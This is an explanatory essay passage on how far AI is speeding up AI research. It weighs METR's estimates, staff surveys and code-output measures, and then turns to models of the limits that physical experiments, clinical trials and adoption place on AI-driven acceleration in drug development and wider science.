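Cotra's estimate of ten fits four months of AI-driven acceleration and returns to research, r, of about 2. A full year at that pace would need a larger uplift than almost anyone claims, even with fairly good returns. So if progress really has been twice as fast for a year, something besides faster researchers probably contributed, or returns are falling more slowly than the historical estimates suggest. METR's findings support both explanations, since it thinks other causes mattered in late 2025 and has not seen strongly diminishing returns.

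Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired.

METR's finding is well above what some close observers expected. Mowshowitz says that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. That matches Greenblatt's April estimate of a 1.55-fold labour uplift, which his rule converts to a capability speed-up of about 1.2. By the same rule, a capability speed-up of 1.9 would require a labour uplift about three times his April estimate.

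### Why staff reports are weak evidence

Cotra notes that her estimate of ten is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's estimates are compatible with a wide range of uplifts and would also have fitted a survey result of three. If the uplift really were 12 and nothing else had changed, Greenblatt's rule would give a capability speed-up of 2.9, near the top of METR's range. The reported uplift of 12 is consistent with a speed-up of 1.9 only if staff exaggerate or if new ideas are already harder to find, which would offset much of their extra speed.

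METR calls the October figures very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service, where staff voted with emoji reactions and put little effort into their answers. A gain for one person also isn't the same as a gain for the whole company, since an engineer who writes an experiment ten times faster may still wait just as long for its results.

METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic had used an earlier, more formal staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

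People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools, but thought the tools had made them faster. Kwa attributes part of this mistake to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply to Anthropic's staff. The tools have also improved a lot since then. The trial is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's researchers are slower with AI. It is still a good reason not to treat their figure of 12 as a measurement.

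Changes between polls may be more informative than the answers in any one poll. If the same people exaggerate by the same factor each time, a doubling in their answers still reflects a doubling in their productivity. But staff may get more enthusiastic with each new model, or use it for more work that they would otherwise have skipped, and either could raise their answers faster than their productivity.

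### Estimating uplift from code

Code output is a more objective measure than self-reported productivity, since Anthropic can count it directly. Kwa estimates a 2.8-fold labour uplift from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge. In the simplest version of the estimate, coding used to take half of researchers' time and their total output is proportional to the square root of their code output, so eight times as much code means 2.83 times as much total output.

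Kwa found that this hardly depends on how easily code can replace a researcher's other work, such as planning experiments or reading results. He used the substitution formula again, with σ now measuring how easily code can replace that work. For each value of σ, he calculated how much faster AI must make coding for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming that they divide their time sensibly.

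| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code can't easily replace other work, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous speed-up in coding explains the extra code. That speed-up frees so much time for other tasks that the total uplift is still large. If code can easily replace other work, researchers code nearly all day, and a much smaller speed-up explains the extra code. The total uplift is almost the same in both cases. This is partly luck, because the match is closest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

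The calculation is also evidence against a strict bottleneck within researchers' own work. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only double their output of both, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because lower values require implausible speed-ups. But the calculation is about replacing one kind of labour with another, so it isn't direct evidence about replacing experiments with thinking.

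Kwa's answer is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. He considers several objections:

- AI may speed up unimportant code more than code on which a large experiment depends. Allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.
- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers using AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task, though the estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1.
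- Researchers may produce code that barely helps their research, either because it has become so cheap or because making it is fun. Kwa has no good estimate of how much this matters.

He doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, then rose to 5.8 times and eight times in the next two quarters. For longer code to explain that increase, the newer models would have to write far more verbose code than earlier ones. He estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with other work would raise it. For example, if AI made all non-coding tasks 1.3 times as productive, the figure of 2.8 would become 3.2.

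By Greenblatt's rule, Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.5 gives a capability speed-up of about 1.4, well below METR's estimate of 1.9. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Kwa's covers only the effects of coding in the second quarter of the year, while METR's includes models that Anthropic finished later. If the real uplift doubled, as the figures in the staff polls did, it would have risen from 2.5 to five, which is about what a speed-up of 1.9 requires. This assumes that the polls measured the change accurately and that experimental compute did not increase.

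Kwa also warns that a threshold based only on AI's contribution can miss most of the change in pace. He says compute is tripling every year. If experimental compute rises eightfold in two years while labour uplift reaches 3.5, research becomes 5.1 times as fast under Greenblatt's rule, but AI contributes only a factor of two. The rule leaves out falling returns, so actual progress would speed up by less, but there would still be a gap between the total speedup and AI's contribution.

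### Whether the feedback loop is strong enough

None of these estimates shows that acceleration will sustain itself. That depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next one. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a calibration of their model that measures AI improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration sustains itself only if one extra point raises research productivity by about 15%, and they estimate the observed gain at about 9%.

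Over ten points, a gain of 9% per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times at 15%. On these figures, the feedback loop has about 60% of the required strength. AI would still speed up research considerably, but each round of improvement would add too little research to offset the growing difficulty of the next.

In an essay that month, *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam was much more sceptical. He argued that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 1.6 times.

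Much of a difference that large could come from which part of the loop is measured. Suppose ten points of progress make researchers 2.4 times as productive. By Greenblatt's rule, algorithmic progress would then be 1.6 times as fast and capability progress 1.4 times as fast. Researchers' productivity would have risen by 140%, but the pace of new models by only 40%. Public evidence also lags behind what companies have internally. Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, and the models that changed METR's estimate weren't public.

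METR's later finding weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that progress has not visibly sped up. Progress at one leading company probably did speed up, and some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. But a feedback loop far too weak to sustain itself can still produce a one-off doubling, so Naam could still be right that there will be no explosion, even if he is wrong about the present pace.

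Even if Anthropic's scores rise twice as fast, Cunningham and colleagues' 9% estimate may still hold, because each point may add no more to research productivity than before. Revising the estimate would require knowing how much labour uplift grew over a given number of points. The staff polls offer a crude test. Productivity doubles after about eight points at 9% per point, or about five at the 15% threshold. Taken literally, the polls would therefore put the loop above the threshold if the newest internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, and below even the 9% estimate if it scored more than eight points above.

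Cotra thinks acceleration could compound very quickly, because better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. She says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks AI that can improve itself without people could be less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's less extreme projection that Anthropic's research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027.

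These extrapolations assume that the loop is above the threshold or soon will be. METR's report makes that more plausible than it was in September, since a company with strongly diminishing returns would have had trouble doubling its pace. But the doubling is weaker evidence about the loop's strength if it needed more chips as well as faster researchers. Anthropic hasn't published the figures for experimental compute that would show how much each contributed.

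## Fields where experiments take physical time

When Anthropic's researchers got faster, the company could buy them more chips. In fields that depend on slow physical processes, money and thought can only partly shorten the wait for results. A cell culture takes days or weeks to grow, a cancer trial has to last long enough to show whether patients live longer, and a batch of advanced chips spends months in the factory.

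Money can buy more experiments at once, but it can't speed up experiments that have to run one after another. AI companies face that limit too, but their experiments usually take less time, and better code can shorten them.

### Jones's model of research tasks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sets out a model that can describe any field. (This is the economist Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones behind the growth equation.) He treats research as a range of tasks, numbered j from 0 to 1, and writes the pace of progress as

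Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ below 0.

Z is whatever researchers in the field want to improve, such as how long people live with a heart condition, and Ż is how fast it improves. r(j) is the output of task j, ζ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. θ sets the strength of bottlenecks. The further it is below zero, the more the slowest tasks hold back the rest. θ has the same role as ρ in the substitution formula, so a θ of −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

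People can do every task, and machines (microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI) can do some of them. The laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible. How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and θ.

Jones defines "marginal returns to intelligence", a phrase from Amodei, as the percentage by which progress speeds up when machines get 1% better at their tasks. In the model, this equals the share of the research budget spent on machines. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries, so machines that are 1% better speed up progress by at most about 0.33%. The return falls as machines improve, because their tasks take up a shrinking share of the budget.

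For a large improvement, by a factor λ, the pace rises by a factor of

η = [1 − s(1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

and s is the machines' share of spending. In Jones's worked case θ is −1 and s is one third. If machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25 times.

The figure of 2.25 multiplies two gains of 1.5. The first follows from Amdahl's law, because a third of the work no longer causes any delay. The second comes from spending the money saved on the other tasks. That can help if those tasks need more staff, but it can't shorten a three-year wait for a trial to finish. In fields with long waits, 2.25 is probably too high.

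With θ = −1, the limit on the speed-up is 1 divided by the square of the share of spending that AI does not affect. The table shows the limits when AI also takes over some of the tasks people do now.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Limit if all machine inputs become infinitely productive | Limit if half of machine spending is on things AI can't improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
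| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | none | 36 |

Jones gives the 2.25, 4 and 225 in the middle column and the 1.44 in the last, and the rest follow from the same formula. Taking over more tasks matters far more than getting better at a few. But even if equipment and buildings originally took only a sixth of the budget, they reduce the limit from 225 to 18. This is why Jones thinks superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, but perhaps only modestly speed up drug development or particle physics.

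His evidence for a θ of −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and got about −1 for the median field. But they looked at how the abilities of different people combine in a team, not at how people combine with machines.

He also argues from experience. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. Examples like this show that the task was a small part of the work, but they are only weak evidence about θ. Even with an elasticity of 1, where there is no strict bottleneck, a 40-million-fold gain on a task with a weight of 2% would speed up research only 1.4 times.

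### Why Amodei still expects a large speed-up

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, accepts that intelligence runs into other limits. He lists five:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
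- Complexity. In a chaotic system, even an enormous increase in computing power lets us predict only slightly further ahead.
- People. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials all take time to change.
- Physical laws, such as the minimum energy a computation needs.

He thinks these limits are tightest at first and loosen as AI finds ways around them. For instance, AI might develop a cell-based test to replace an experiment on live animals.

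He guesses that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies, would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are ways to measure living things or intervene in them, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks smarter researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

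He gives several reasons. The same few people often make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used for general gene editing. The successful projects were often small ones that few people believed in, so money doesn't seem to have been the main constraint. And most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

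The CRISPR example is good evidence that thought was the missing input in at least one important case. But generalising from it introduces selection bias, because we remember the neglected ideas that worked and forget the ones that failed. If a hundred ideas had looked as promising as CRISPR in 1990, someone would still have had to test them. Researchers' repeated success could also come partly from having a better laboratory.

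Amodei is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. His forecast therefore includes a limit from experiments. He differs from Jones mainly on how much of biology AI would take over. He imagines AI that designs experiments, directs laboratory staff and invents new methods, which would put it near the bottom of Jones's table, where even the cautious column shows a tenfold speed-up.

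### Limits outside the laboratory

A discovery only helps people once someone turns it into a product and others start using it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect this process to spread AI's transformative effects over decades. They distinguish AI methods, applications and adoption, and argue that each advances at its own speed. In their newsletter of the same name, they write that many of the limits on AI's power are external to it, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They compare this to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

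In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how an AI system would become reliable enough for jobs like booking travel. Narayanan thinks it can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, its developer needs about 30,000 uses in a row without a failure. At 100 uses a day, that takes 300 days, however intelligent the system is. Similarly, ruling out a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 with the same confidence requires testing about 30,000 patients and finding no cases.

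A developer could avoid the wait by testing in a realistic simulation. Narayanan agrees that truly convincing simulations would count against his view, and that AI that learned from games and then did well at open-ended tasks would too. Cotra's main reply is that the slowest adopters don't determine when the first large effects appear. AI companies could use AI mostly for their own research, and the rest of the world might notice little until late.

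Narayanan said he would change his mind substantially if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems leading teams and controlling significant money. METR's later work at Anthropic did not provide that evidence, since staff there said AI mostly assists people.

Slow adoption is a weaker objection in medicine than in most fields. Amodei points out that doctors and patients generally use new drugs once they exist. The delays come earlier, while researchers are still testing whether a drug works.

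### Drug development

The first trials of a drug in people mainly test whether it is safe, and typically take several months. The second phase can take up to two years. The third, which often involves hundreds or thousands of patients, usually takes one to four years.

Suppose a drug needs five years of laboratory and animal work, six years of trials (including the gaps between them) and one year of review by a regulator. If AI makes the laboratory and animal work ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If that work took no time, the speed-up would still be only 1.7 times.

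AI has so far helped most with the early steps. The best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that experiments at their current rate would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But it notes that experiments can reveal finer details that matter for drugs. More accurate protein structures also don't shorten the time a patient's tumour takes to respond to treatment. Jones cites AlphaFold as a huge gain on one task that hasn't sped up drug design as a whole very much.

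Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so the trial needs many patients. This argument is strong because the number of patients needed in a standard two-group trial is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. With the usual statistical requirements, a trial needs about 800 patients to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 50 for an effect four times as large.

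Cutting the number of patients doesn't shorten a trial in proportion. If doctors recruit 20 patients a month and follow each for a year, the large trial takes 52 months and the small one about 15. The small trial has a sixteenth of the patients but takes more than a quarter of the time, because each patient must still be followed for a year. A trial of a drug against ageing might have to follow people for decades. Small trials also can't rule out rare side effects, though regulators may accept that risk when a drug works very well.

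Covid vaccines show that people can develop medicines much faster when they try. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He expects that drugs that work well could take about a year each. But a vaccine trial for a fast-spreading disease can finish quickly because many participants soon encounter the virus. A company testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait much longer for enough people to fall ill.

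AI could also increase the number of new drugs that arrive each year without shortening the time each one takes. Suppose companies start 100 trial programmes a year and ten succeed. If AI picks better candidates and 30 succeed, patients get three times as many new drugs from the same number of trials. The extra drugs would start to arrive six or seven years later, when the first of the better candidates had finished their trials.

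*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a series of screens and finds that predicting slightly better which compounds will work can matter more than screening ten times as many. This may help explain why research productivity in medicine has fallen even though screening has become much faster.

A simple version of the calculation shows why. Suppose the true quality of compounds follows a bell curve, a laboratory test predicts it imperfectly, and the company picks the compound with the best test score. On average, that compound's true quality equals the expected best score multiplied by the correlation between test scores and true quality.

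| Compounds screened | Quality of the pick if the correlation is 0.5 | Quality of the pick if the correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 100,000 | 2.19 | 2.63 |

Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average compound. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps as much as screening ten times as many compounds, and it helps more than that if the company already screens 10,000 compounds.

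So better judgement can replace very many cheap early experiments and make the expensive late ones succeed more often. But learning to predict better is difficult when a drug company finds out whether a prediction about patients was right only after years of trials, whereas an AI company can train a predictor on the logs of 1,000 training runs. AI could still learn a lot from old trial data. Amodei also hopes that AI will develop cell and animal tests that match human results more closely, which would raise the correlation directly, but researchers would have to check those tests against results in people.

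### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Some laboratories now combine robots with software that reads each result and picks the next experiment. The robots save labour and can work at night. The software reduces the number of experiments needed, but this doesn't always save time.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the best temperature for a reaction to within 2% of the possible range. The yield rises to a single peak and then falls, and each experiment takes a week. A program that chooses each temperature after seeing the last result needs about ten experiments, while a chemist who tests evenly spaced temperatures all at once needs 99.

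| Ovens | Experiments | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | about 10 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |

The program with one oven uses a tenth of the experiments but takes ten times as long. With seven ovens, it can choose seven temperatures at a time, which saves most of the experiments and time. The best choice depends on whether ovens or time is scarcer.

The size of the saving also depends on what the program is compared with. A random temperature has a 2% chance of landing in a given window of that width, so random choice takes about 50 tries on average. The program is therefore five times as efficient as random choice and ten times as efficient as the evenly spaced search. With three independent settings instead of one, the full grid needs almost a million experiments and the program about 30. But no competent chemist would test the full grid, so that comparison greatly overstates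 what the program adds. The useful baseline is an expert with the same robots, time and earlier results.

Automation speeds up research most in fields whose experiments are short and repeatable. If a chemist spends an hour setting up a ten-minute reaction, a robot could run many times more reactions in the same period. A robot that instantly sets up a three-week cell culture saves only the hour of setup.

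### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would probably bring a century's worth of progress in technology as a whole in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems can together match the research effort of all human scientists. They accept that drug development and particle physics would speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

They use a growth equation with falling returns, calibrated on the whole economy. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. To make progress ten times as fast and keep it there for a decade, total research effort would have to rise about 620-fold. In their conservative scenario AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (They later give this as ten billion-fold, but ten million is what fivefold growth produces.)

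This first calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for laboratories, equipment and physical work, they write research effort as

S = C^γ · P^(1−γ),

where C is cognitive labour and P stands for the physical inputs. They set γ, the weight of cognitive labour, at 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of US research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the initial jump in cognitive labour has to be 3.73 times as large as before, and its later growth has to be faster too. They round the total requirement up to 10,000-fold, still far below the ten million they expect.

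The weight could easily be lower. Research wages pay for people who feed mice and repair instruments as well as for thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could also take over some of the work that now counts as non-labour spending. Repeating their calculation with other weights gives the following:

| Weight of cognitive labour (γ) | Growth in cognitive labour needed over the decade |
|---|---|
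| 1 | 620-fold |
| 0.7 | about 9,800-fold |
| 0.5 | about 380,000-fold |
| 0.4 | about 9.6 million-fold |
| 0.3 | about 2 billion-fold |

So the result holds for any weight of about 0.4 or more, even in the conservative scenario. With a weight of 0.3, it would hold only if AI grew much faster.

The result depends far more on the form of the equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cobb–Douglas formula, in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.71 instead, with the same weight of 0.7 and fixed physical inputs, research effort can rise at most 20-fold. After their allowance for duplicated work, progress can be at most 9.6 times as fast, before ideas start to get harder to find. At an elasticity of 0.5, Jones's central case, it can be at most 2.5 times as fast. With either value, no amount of AI would produce a century of progress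 in a decade unless people or robots also built more laboratories.

Jones starts from almost the same fact as MacAskill and Moorhouse, that labour is about 70% of research spending. Their conclusions differ mostly because they disagree about how easily the other 30% can become a bottleneck, and none of them has measured this for AI and physical experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge a version of the problem in a footnote, which they credit to Phil Trammell. If researchers can do fewer tasks in parallel as their numbers grow, progress might rise only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort would then make progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find. Adding their own weight of 0.7 to that formula lowers the factor to about 9.5.

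Their main defence is that physical inputs wouldn't stay fixed. If experiments became the scarcest part of research, companies would build more laboratories, move people into running experiments, and later use robots. This would help a lot if it happened quickly. With an elasticity of 0.71, doubling the physical inputs would raise the limit on the pace from 9.6 to about 16, but it wouldn't shorten experiments that have to run in series.

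They also argue that the slowest fields don't set the overall pace, because progress is an average across fields. Jones thinks bottlenecks apply again when technologies combine in an economy. Suppose half the economy improves ten times as fast as before and the other half improves at its old rate. Overall productivity at first grows 5.5 times as fast. But goods from the fast half become cheap, so unless people buy far more of them, spending shifts to the slow half and overall productivity growth slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that sectors can shrink in this way. Their forecast is therefore more plausible as a claim about how much people and AI would discover than about how much richer or healthier people would be after ten years.
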